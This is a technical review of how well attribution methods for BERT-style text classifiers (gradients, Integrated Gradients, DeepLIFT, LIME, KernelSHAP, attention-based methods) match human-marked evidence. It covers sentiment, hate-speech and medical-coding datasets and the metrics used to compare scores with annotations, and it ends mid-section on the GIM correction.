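# How well attribution methods for transformer classifiers recover human-marked evidence

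## What does it mean for an attribution method to recover human evidence?

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or harmless for a comment, or a set of billing codes for a hospital record. The classifier gives no reasons for its label, so attribution methods try to supply them afterwards by scoring each word's contribution to the output. People can also mark the words that justify the label. An attribution method recovers human evidence to the extent that its high scores fall on the words people marked.

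Most research on the question uses BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) or one of its close successors. These models are small by present standards but still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists them as one of five families suited to fast, bounded decisions such as spam filtering, where a specialized model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds and a large language model typically takes half a second to five seconds.

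### One review, from words to label

BERT first cuts a review into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 30,000. The invented review "Superb acting and a moving story. 8/10" has ten tokens: six words, a full stop, "8", "/" and "10". BERT then adds a special classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator at the end, which makes twelve. Each token becomes an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of the model. It is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text in tasks that compare two.

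The twelve vectors pass through twelve layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the operations for text-generating models, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In BERT it receives information from the whole text, and the algebra is otherwise much the same. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads (twelve in base BERT), and for position $i$ it computes

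$$\text{Attn}_i=\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,x_j W^h_V W^h_O,\qquad a^h_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW^h_Q)(x_jW^h_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the $W$ matrices are learned, $d_h$ is the width of one head, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. So each head takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from all twelve positions. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each, and narrows the result back to 768: $\text{FFN}(z)=g(zW_{in})W_{out}$.

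Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. A residual connection adds the block's output to its input, and layer normalization then rescales the sum: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One BERT layer is therefore

$$z_i=\text{LN}(x_i+\text{Attn}_i),\qquad x'_i=\text{LN}(z_i+\text{FFN}(z_i))$$

After one layer, the vector at "superb" already contains some information from "acting" and "8". After twelve layers, the CLS vector, which started out the same for every review, contains a mixture of information from the whole text. The classification head uses only this vector. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix with one row per label, which gives one raw score, or logit, per label. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. For example, logits of 3.1 for positive and −2.4 for negative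 give a probability of 0.996 for positive.

This mixing makes attribution hard. The logit depends on all twelve embeddings through many non-linear steps, and no single number inside the network measures how much "superb" contributed.

### Scores and marks

An attribution is a list of scores, one per token, for one chosen output. The choice of output matters when a text can have many labels. For example, a model that can assign thousands of medical codes to a record has a separate attribution for each code.

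Methods arrive at the scores in different ways:

- Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a token's embedding.
- Attention methods read the weights $a_{ij}$, from one layer or several chained together, as a trace of where information came from.
- Decomposition methods split the vectors inside the network, or the final logit, into parts that each belong to one input token. ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), and the later DecompX are the two that matter most here.
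- Perturbation methods, useful mainly as a comparison, delete or mask tokens and record how the output moves.

The categories of attribution methods are not sharply divided. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) groups ALTI with other measures of how vectors mix inside the network, and notes that gradient scores differ because they also use the classification layer at the top.

The choice of attribution method can greatly change how important a token appears. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four common methods on one BERT sentiment classifier and one sentence. The token "eastwood" received the highest score under a plain gradient method, the lowest under two others, and a middling one under the fourth. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names could not have told from these scores whether it did.

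Human marks seem a natural standard for judging attribution methods. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with marked evidence, defines a rationale as a snippet that supports an output. For computation, the rationale becomes a mask, with 1 for each token inside it and 0 for each token outside. In the example review, an annotator might mark "Superb acting" and "moving story", giving a human rationale of two evidence spans and four tokens.

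Annotators can mark just enough evidence to justify the label, which DeYoung and colleagues call sufficient, or all the evidence there is, which they call comprehensive. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues paid for a second round of marking because the original annotators had not marked all the evidence. The share of text marked also varies. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that marks cover about 35% of the words in one-sentence film comments and 11% in full reviews averaging 774 words. Annotators also don't agree perfectly with one another. On the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

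Some labels have no words to mark. For example, Carton and colleagues include a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks, so comments labeled "no attack" have nothing highlighted.

### When a correct attribution must disagree with people

An attribution's plausibility is how well it agrees with what people regard as the evidence. It is easily confused with faithfulness, which is how well the attribution reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people. Overlap with human rationales is the usual proxy for plausibility, as *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes.

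Two classifiers could both label the example review positive, one depending on the prose and the other on the rating at the end. The scores below are invented, but each column is a faithful attribution of its own classifier.

| Token | Annotator's mark | Classifier that depends on the prose | Classifier that depends on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| acting | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
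| and | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| a | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| moving | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| story | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| . | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| / | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

For the prose classifier, the four highest scores fall on the four marked tokens, but for the rating classifier only one of them does. A method that ranked "superb" and "moving" highest for both classifiers would match the annotator's marks more closely but would be wrong about the rating classifier.

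*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a program that searches for a small edit that changes a model's label. The paper applies it to a review classifier with 95.9% test accuracy. In one glowing review, changing 7/10 to 4/10 turned the label negative, even though all the words of praise remained.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a BERT classifier depends on ratings in the text, using 100 reviews that contained one. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the labels. Replacing it with its opposite (a 1 became a 9) changed 34%, and forcing it to the far end of the scale changed 38%. The classifier therefore depends partly on the rating, but most labels stayed the same even when the rating contradicted the rest of the review. Deletion probably changed fewer labels than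 replacement because the remaining text, such as praise, still points to the same label. Deletion alone would have made the rating look almost unimportant. A simple gradient method placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five top-scored tokens in 64% of these reviews, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input, did so in 78%. Random scores did so in 1.7%.

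Whether a sensible annotator would mark 8/10 as evidence of a positive review depends on the instructions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat the rating as an artifact because they take the task to be judging sentiment from prose. Other shortcuts are less debatable. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model rewrite inputs to remove a suspect surface pattern while keeping the meaning, then measured how far the classifier's probability fell. Their main test was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT depended on nine of ten suspect patterns, such as word overlap between the sentences or a negation in the second. RoBERTa, a successor with stronger pre-training, depended on six. For toxicity, both models depended on all ten patterns the search found, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Each measured effect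 is an upper bound on the effect of a single pattern, because the edits also removed other patterns that occurred with it.

The same procedure found no shortcuts in the sentiment task. The candidates were words that express sentiment, which correlate with the label because sentiment is what the task measures. This result doesn't rule out the rating shortcut, but it suggests that human marks are a fairer standard for some tasks than for others.

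Annotators also miss evidence. In one comment from the data of Carton and colleagues, the annotator marked one insult and overlooked another. Removing the marked insult barely changed the classifier's prediction, because the other insult was enough to support it. An attribution method that gave the overlooked insult a high score would have been right about the model but penalized for disagreeing with the annotator.

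Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its output, so they can judge only whether the explanation looks reasonable. Tests of faithfulness usually mask tokens instead. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the top-scored tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those tokens are kept. The review ratings show that these tests also have problems when evidence is redundant. Plausible methods may still tend to be the faithful ones, but experiments are needed to test this.

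### Who needs the evidence

Medical coding is the clearest case. After each hospital admission, a professional coder reads the record and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) describes the job as sifting through thousands of words to choose from over 140,000 codes. A classifier can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the passage that supports each one, and an attribution could point to that passage.

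The evidence an attribution method has to recover can be very short. *MDACE* (2023) is a set of 302 hospital charts in which professional coders marked the text supporting each code, and *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the average evidence span in it is about two tokens long. One team of coders marked only enough text to justify each code, while the other tried to mark all the evidence, which took so much longer that it finished only 52 charts.

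A coder mostly needs an attribution to be plausible. If the highlighted passage justifies the code, the code is right, regardless of how the classifier reached it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. The judge cannot check the prediction against the text in the same way, and has to trust that the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. A developer looking for shortcuts the classifier has learned also needs a faithful explanation, because the useful highlights are the ones no annotator would have marked.

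### Attribution after training and trained extractors

All the methods above are applied to a trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is to train a model that produces its evidence along with its label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) traces this idea for text to a 2016 proposal by Lei and colleagues. In that design, a selector picks words from the text and a classifier receives only those words. A later version adds a second classifier that receives the leftover words, and trains the selector to leave no words that would help this classifier predict the label.

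DeYoung and colleagues regard such extraction as faithful by construction, since the classifier sees only the extracted words. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by always picking a certain kind of token for positive reviews. The classifier then still depends only on the selected words, but those words do not explain the label. Training is also unstable, and accuracy often drops. Brinner and Zarrieß's own model avoids the encoding problem by training its classifier on the full text and learning the token scores at the same time.

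Other systems learn directly from marked evidence. Edin and colleagues describe an earlier coding model trained to match its attention weights to the coders' marks, and *From Documents to Spans* (2026) applies span-based training to coding with large language models. Such marks are expensive, and each new code system or version needs its own.

A model's agreement with coders' marks measures how well it learned what people count as evidence, if it was trained on those marks. When a classifier is trained only on labels, and an attribution method applied afterwards picks out the two tokens that coders marked in a record of several thousand, the match has to come from what the classifier learned without the marks and from the method's ability to find it.

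## How is the match between token scores and marked spans measured?

Attribution methods give each token a numerical score, while annotators mark each word as evidence or not. To compare the two, researchers must decide how to treat negative scores and words split into several tokens, how many tokens to select, and what counts as a match. These choices vary between studies, so the same token scores can produce very different results.

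### From raw scores to selected tokens

People mark whole words, but attribution methods for BERT score the pieces it splits words into. "Unloading", for example, might become "un" and "loading". If the pieces score 0.10 and 0.30, the word scores 0.40 when researchers add them, 0.30 when they take the larger, and 0.20 when they average them. Another word with a score of 0.35 would rank below "unloading" in the first case and above it in the other two. Researchers can also keep the pieces separate and copy the human mark onto each, but then a long medical term counts several times in the result and a short one only once.

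Some methods give signed scores, which are negative for tokens that push the output away from the label. In a positive review, "overlong" might score −0.3. Taking absolute values would count it as strong evidence, though an annotator justifying "positive" would leave it unmarked. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, set negative scores to zero. For their gradient methods, Edin and colleagues score each token by the length of a vector with one number per embedding dimension. Length is never negative, so they don't have to decide how to treat negative scores, but evidence against a code looks the same as evidence for it.

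The next step is to decide which tokens count as selected. One way is to set a score threshold using validation data. *MDACE* tried a series of thresholds on 60 charts, kept the one with the best F1 (defined below), and applied it to 61 test charts. This requires some human marks even if the classifier never trained on any. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) notes that scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so a fixed threshold may select half of a short text and nothing in a long one.

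The other common way is to take the k highest-scored tokens. For *HateXplain*, a collection of social media posts with marked evidence, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used the top five because annotators highlighted about five tokens on average. Talukdar and colleagues used the same posts but selected every token that scored at or above the post's median, which is at least half of them. The average post has 23 tokens, and annotators highlighted about 5.5 in posts they judged hateful or offensive. The median rule would therefore select about six unmarked tokens in a typical post even if the ranking were perfect.

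### A worked example

Suppose a text has ten tokens and the annotator marked tokens 4 to 6. Method A ranks token 5 highest, followed by 9, 6, 2 and 4. Its top three are 5, 9 and 6, and two of these are marked. With $S$ for the selected tokens and $M$ for the marked ones, the basic measures are

$$P=\frac{|S\cap M|}{|S|},\qquad R=\frac{|S\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap M|}{|S\cup M|}$$

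Precision, $P$, is the share of selected tokens that are marked, here 2/3. Recall, $R$, is the share of marked tokens that the method selected, also 2/3. F1, their harmonic mean, is therefore 2/3 as well. Intersection over union is 0.5, because two tokens are in both sets and four are in at least one. For a single text it equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it is never higher than F1 and ranks selections in the same order.

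Precision at k and recall at k are precision and recall computed on the k highest-scoring tokens. At k = 5, Method A has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 1.

Average precision avoids choosing a k. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, define it by moving down the ranking and weighting each precision by the gain in recall:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

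Recall rises only when a marked token appears, which for Method A happens at ranks 1, 3 and 5. The precisions at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and their average is 0.76. Averaging this value over all texts gives mean average precision. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls, is nearly the same measure. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.71 in this example, so the two measures are not quite interchangeable.

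Method B ranks the same tokens in the order 2, 4, 5, 6, 9.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, top 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| F1, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1, top 4 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| F1, top 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Method A has the higher average precision because its highest-scored token was one that humans marked, but Method B has the higher F1 if the cutoff is four.

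Such reversals also happen with real models. Edin and colleagues scored nine methods on one trained medical coding model. KernelSHAP, a perturbation method that estimates a token's effect by masking many combinations of tokens, had the highest AUPRC (38.9 out of 100) and the lowest F1 (21.5). It also had the lowest recall among the top five tokens, a metric that needs no threshold, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the reversal.

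### Giving credit for spans

Token measures don't account for whether the selected tokens form a phrase, so DeYoung and colleagues also compare spans. A predicted span matches if its intersection over union with some human span is above 0.5, and a score called IOU F1 is calculated from these matches. Method A's top three tokens form two spans, 5–6 and 9. Only the first matches, because it contains two of the human span's three tokens. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and IOU F1 is 0.67. With only the top two tokens, 5 and 9, nothing matches and IOU F1 is zero.

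A model can do well on token measures but badly on span measures. In the results of Mathew and colleagues, BERT's attention weights had a token F1 of 0.497 and an AUPRC of 0.778, compared with 0.369 and 0.643 for the attention weights of an older recurrent network. But the older network had the higher IOU F1, at 0.167 compared with 0.130 for BERT. BERT's highest-scored tokens were probably marked more often but more scattered. The name IOU F1 also doesn't always refer to the same measure. Talukdar and colleagues use it for plain intersection over union on tokens, with no matching of spans.

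Edin and colleagues add three measures that correspond to what a medical coder would notice:

- **Span recall** is the share of human spans in which the method found at least one token. Method A's top three give 1.
- **Cover** is the share of a span's tokens that the method found, counting only spans where it found at least one. Here it is 2/3. Since it leaves out missed spans, a method can have high cover and still miss most of the evidence.
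- **The empty rate** is the share of cases in which no token reaches the threshold, so the coder would see no highlight at all.

The strictest rule is exact span match, which gives no credit for partial overlap. *MDACE* trained a model on coders' marks and checked 50 of its outputs. The model exactly matched 30 of 33 single-token spans, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease", it highlighted only "peptic". Exact match counts this as a failure, but span recall counts it as a success, and a coder would probably find the diagnosis from it.

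Repeated evidence causes a different problem. If a record mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first, a method that highlights only the third mention scores zero. Position-independent matching counts highlighted words as correct if the coder marked the same words elsewhere in the text. On discharge summaries, this raised the token F1 of the model trained on coders' marks from 43.0 to 56.8. It can also credit false matches, such as "hr" for hour with "hr" for heart rate.

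### What the main datasets contain

The first five datasets below belong to the ERASER collection. Their shares come from its training data, except for the exhaustive figures, which come from small subsets that annotators marked again.

| Dataset | Text and label | Tokens per text | Share marked | Annotation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Review; positive or negative | 774 | 9% (19% exhaustive) | Phrases that support the label |
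| BoolQ | Wikipedia article; answer to a yes/no question | 3,583 | 7% | A passage of about 110 tokens |
| FEVER | Source text; claim supported or refuted | 327 | 20% | Sentences that settle the claim |
| Evidence Inference | Clinical trial report; effect of a treatment | 4,761 | 1.3% (4.5% exhaustive) | Passages of about 39 tokens |
| e-SNLI | Two sentences; whether the second follows from the first | 16 | 27% | Single words, with rules that depend on the label |
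| HateXplain | Social media post; hateful, offensive or normal | 23 | About 23% | Words or phrases; nothing in normal posts |
| MDACE, inpatient | Hospital chart; billing codes | 19,372 | 0.15% | Enough evidence for each code |
| MDACE, professional-fee | Hospital chart; billing codes | 11,116 | 1.9% | All evidence for each code |

Annotation rules affect the score a method can get. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the sentences contradicted each other. If the label was neutral, they could mark words only in the second sentence, so a token in the first sentence can never count as correct for these pairs, even though a classifier may well compare both sentences before it outputs "neutral".

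When annotators marked all the evidence in the movie reviews, the share of marked text doubled. An attribution that found the additional evidence would have lower precision against the original marks than against the new ones, even though the method and the model were the same.

For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. Three crowd workers labeled each post. If the majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three of the workers highlighted the evidence.

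The MDACE researchers hired four coders, two for inpatient billing and two for professional fees (the bills for clinicians' work). The charts came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one US hospital. In a trial on three charts, the coders in each pair worked independently and then settled their differences. The coders then read charts in batches of 50 for two months. They assigned codes from scratch, as they would at work, and could then check the hospital's original codes for anything they had missed. They used the newer ICD-10 system, and a program translated their codes into ICD-9, which the hospital had used.

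The inpatient coders confirmed only 45% of the hospital's codes. More than 37% of the inpatient records lacked the notes on operations that coders need for procedure codes, and coding standards may have changed since the hospital assigned its codes. Only confirmed codes have marked spans, so the dataset can't be used to test attributions for unconfirmed codes.

An inpatient chart has about 13 marked spans for 11 codes. For each code, roughly two and a half tokens are marked, or one in every 7,700 tokens of the chart. Experiments usually give the model less text than the full chart. Edin and colleagues use only the discharge summary, which contains 87% of the inpatient evidence, and cut it off at 6,000 tokens.

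### Why an F1 on one dataset says little about another

If a share $\rho$ of a text is marked, randomly chosen tokens have an expected precision of $\rho$. Randomly choosing as many tokens as the annotator marked gives an expected F1 of $\rho$ too. Highlighting the whole text gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\rho$, so F1 rises to $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. This is 0.43 for e-SNLI, where 27% of the text is marked, and 0.026 for Evidence Inference, where 1.3% is marked. An F1 of 0.40 would therefore be worse than highlighting everything on e-SNLI, but about fifteen times as high as highlighting everything on Evidence Inference.

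Ranking measures have the same problem. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores and obtained an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, 0.074 on BoolQ, 0.244 on FEVER, 0.259 on movie reviews and 0.357 on e-SNLI. Most of these are close to the share of marked text, if the exhaustive figure is used for the reviews. Short texts have higher baselines because a marked token can easily land near the top by luck. For $n$ tokens of which $m$ are marked, the expected average precision of a random ranking is

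$$\frac{1}{n}\left[h_n+\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,(n-h_n)\right],\qquad h_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

With ten tokens and three marked, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.45. Method A's 0.76 is therefore less impressive than it seems when compared with 0.30, the share of tokens that are marked. With 16 tokens and four marked, the formula gives 0.37, close to the measured baseline for e-SNLI.

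The density of marked text doesn't explain every random score. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions in the same collection, annotators marked about 27% of the text, yet random scores reached 0.594. Gradient scores reached 0.585, slightly worse than random. On BoolQ, 0.585 would have been eight times the random score. Measuring the random baseline on the test texts is therefore safer than inferring it from the density.

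Chance F1 is extremely low on medical records. On MDACE, Edin and colleagues got an F1 of 0.4 out of 100 from random scores, so an F1 of 40 is a hundred times chance there but would be unremarkable on e-SNLI.

### How the choice of k changes the ranking of methods

A random baseline makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't determine how many tokens to select. In 2023, Kamp and colleagues tested the effect of this number, k, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI examples that at least three people had annotated. They compared two perturbation methods (LIME and Partition SHAP) with four gradient methods (plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input).

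Agreement@k is the average share of methods that put a token in their top k, taken over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, 1 means identical selections and 0.5 means no token in common. Tokens that neither method selected are excluded because agreement about unimportant words would inflate the result. Agreement still tends to rise with k, because two selections are identical once both include the whole sentence.

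At small k, the perturbation methods agreed better with people than the gradient methods, which needed a larger k to reach a similar level. A comparison of only the top one or two tokens would therefore favor perturbation, and a longer list would narrow the gap. The choice of k may partly explain why earlier studies contradicted each other about which family agrees better with people, though those studies also used different tasks, data and models.

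Kamp and colleagues proposed letting k vary with the text. Their procedure selects a token if its score exceeds both neighbours' scores and the sentence average. It selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while people highlighted an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 3. Under this rule the perturbation methods lost their advantage. But the improvement was small when the fixed k was already sensible. For Input×Gradient, agreement with the other methods was 0.10 higher than with k = 1, 0.02 higher than with k = 4, and no higher than with any k above 5. The procedure is mainly useful when nobody knows how many words people would mark.

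### Different words in the same phrase

Two methods can also disagree because they select different words from the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using the same task, model type and six methods. They compared the kinds of words each method placed in its top four. About 10% of the selections by Input×Gradient and both versions of Integrated Gradients were punctuation marks. The classifier is unlikely to use the full stop as a clue, because nearly every example ends in one whatever its label. Plain gradients, LIME and Partition SHAP selected words more like those people chose. The researchers suggest that some methods may locate the right area of a sentence without finding the exact word.

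Clearer evidence comes from 1,963 two-word noun phrases, such as "the ships", in which four of the methods had each selected at least one word. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of these Input×Gradient selected "the" or another determiner. If an annotator marked only "ships", a token measure would count a hit for plain gradients and a miss for Input×Gradient, although both had found the phrase.

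The researchers then used a parser to divide each example into short phrases, about 15 for every 24 tokens, and counted a phrase as selected if any of its tokens was. With a variable k, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases. Some of this rise is due to chance, because two selections are more likely to share a phrase than a token. Random selections scored 0.54 on tokens and 0.57 on phrases, so the margin over chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

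The methods' agreement with annotators, however, was about the same for phrases as for tokens. The methods therefore disagree with each other partly because they pick different tokens within the same phrase, but this apparently explains little of their disagreement with annotators, at least for this model and task.

The 2024 experiments also exposed a fault in the earlier rule for choosing k. Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within a sentence and measured their agreement with the original scores. Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores, but 0.58 to 0.59 with the other methods. Negative scores were part of the cause, since they lower the sentence average used as the threshold and so allow weak peaks to exceed it. When the threshold was the average of the positive scores alone, every method agreed more with the others than with its own shuffled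 scores. The researchers call Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients unreliable, partly because they failed this test, but changing the selection rule was enough for both to pass.

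## How do gradient and attention methods score tokens, and where do they go wrong?

Most gradient and attention scores take little compute, but neither gradients nor attention weights directly measure how much a word contributes to the prediction. The gradient can be close to zero even for a word that matters, and some words with large attention weights can have little effect on the output.

### Gradients, and how a vector becomes a score

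Let $f$ be the logit of the chosen label and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. Backpropagation computes the gradient $g_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$ for all tokens in one backward pass. The plain gradient method scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, $\lVert g_i\rVert_2$. This score measures how sensitive the logit is to changes in the token's embedding, so a token can score high because a different word in its place would change the output, even if the present word adds little.

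Input×Gradient also takes the embedding into account. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and then reduces the result to one number, either with a sum or with a norm:

$$s_i^{\text{sum}}=\sum_d x_{id}\,g_{id},\qquad s_i^{\text{norm}}=\sqrt{\sum_d (x_{id}\,g_{id})^2}$$

Unlike the norm, the sum keeps the sign. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and a token's embedding is (2, 1). If its gradient is (0.5, −1), the products are 1 and −1, so the sum is 0 and the norm is 1.41. If the gradient is (−0.5, −1), both products are −1. The sum is then −2, which indicates strong evidence against the label, but the norm is still 1.41.

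The sum has a simple meaning. As *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out, it is a linear estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Such estimates are reliable for small changes, but removing a word is a large one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show the problem with a tiny network:

$$y=1-\text{ReLU}(1-i_1-i_2)$$

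ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $i_1$ and $i_2$ each equal 1 when a particular word of praise is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is 1 with either word or both, and 0 with neither. When both words are present, a small change to either input does not change the output. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both Input×Gradient scores, even though the two words fully account for the output.

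### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients avoids this by looking at more than one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for each embedding dimension as

$$\text{IG}_{id}=(x_{id}-x'_{id})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{id}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline that should contain no evidence, usually all-zero embeddings for text. In practice, a program computes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the two-word network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and each word scores 0.5.

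These scores sum to 1, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it provides a check on $m$, which is too small if the scores don't add up to the difference. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The check has to be done before taking any norm, because norms don't add up to the difference.

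Completeness holds even if the baseline is a poor one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no text has all-zero embeddings, but they defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points along the path don't correspond to texts either, so some of the averaged gradients describe the network's behavior on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

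DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call a reference, but needs only one backward pass. It first runs the network on the reference and on the real input and records every activation. Then it works backwards like ordinary backpropagation, except that at each non-linear function it replaces the derivative with a ratio of differences:

$$m=\frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

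The Rescale rule replaces the ReLU's derivative with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. In the two-word network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, whereas the derivative would be 0. Each word again scores 0.5.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that, with a zero reference, DeepLIFT can give exactly the same scores as Input×Gradient. This happens, for example, in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside a layer). BERT has bias terms and smoother non-linear functions, so the scores can differ. The Rescale rule applies to functions of a single input, but softmax has many inputs, so a transformer needs additional rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because ratios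 of differences, unlike derivatives, don't obey the chain rule.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion masks one token at a time and records how far the output falls. LIME masks many random sets of tokens, fits a linear regression to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. KernelSHAP weights this regression so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which are a token's average effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. In the two-word network, occlusion scores both words zero because the output doesn't change when only one is masked. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, since whichever word comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here, but the two methods can differ. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, Integrated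 Gradients gives all the credit to the first input and Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. LIME and KernelSHAP can also need a very large number of runs; *AtMan* (2023) puts the number at several hundred thousand and considers both methods impractical for large language models.

### Attention self-repair

Redundant tokens cause a similar problem inside the attention block. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call it attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The value vectors, which are the transformed vectors that the head adds up, are simply the numbers 1, 1 and 0. The output is

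$$0.5\times1+0.5\times1+0\times0=1$$

Softmax produced these weights from three raw scores. If the first score is removed, softmax moves its weight to the second position, so the weights become 0, 1 and 0 and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If both are removed, all the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0.

The gradient misses this joint effect. Write $e_j$ for the raw scores, $a_j$ for the weights, $v_j$ for the values and $z$ for the output. Then

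$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j}=a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(v_j-v_k)$$

For the first position, this is $0.5\,[0.5(1-1)+0(1-0)]=0$. Raising its raw score would only take weight from a position with the same value. The token still gets some credit because it also affects the output through its value, but it gets none for helping determine where the weight goes.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues propose a correction called GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications. GIM leaves the prediction unchanged and alters the backward pass in three places:

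- **Softmax.** GIM halves the raw scores and recomputes the weights, which makes them more even. For example, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. With the values above, the gradient for the first position depends on the product of the first and third weights, which rises from 0.005 to 0.031.
- **Layer normalization.** Removing one part of a vector usually reduces the standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the remaining parts and hides some of the loss. GIM treats the standard deviation as a constant.
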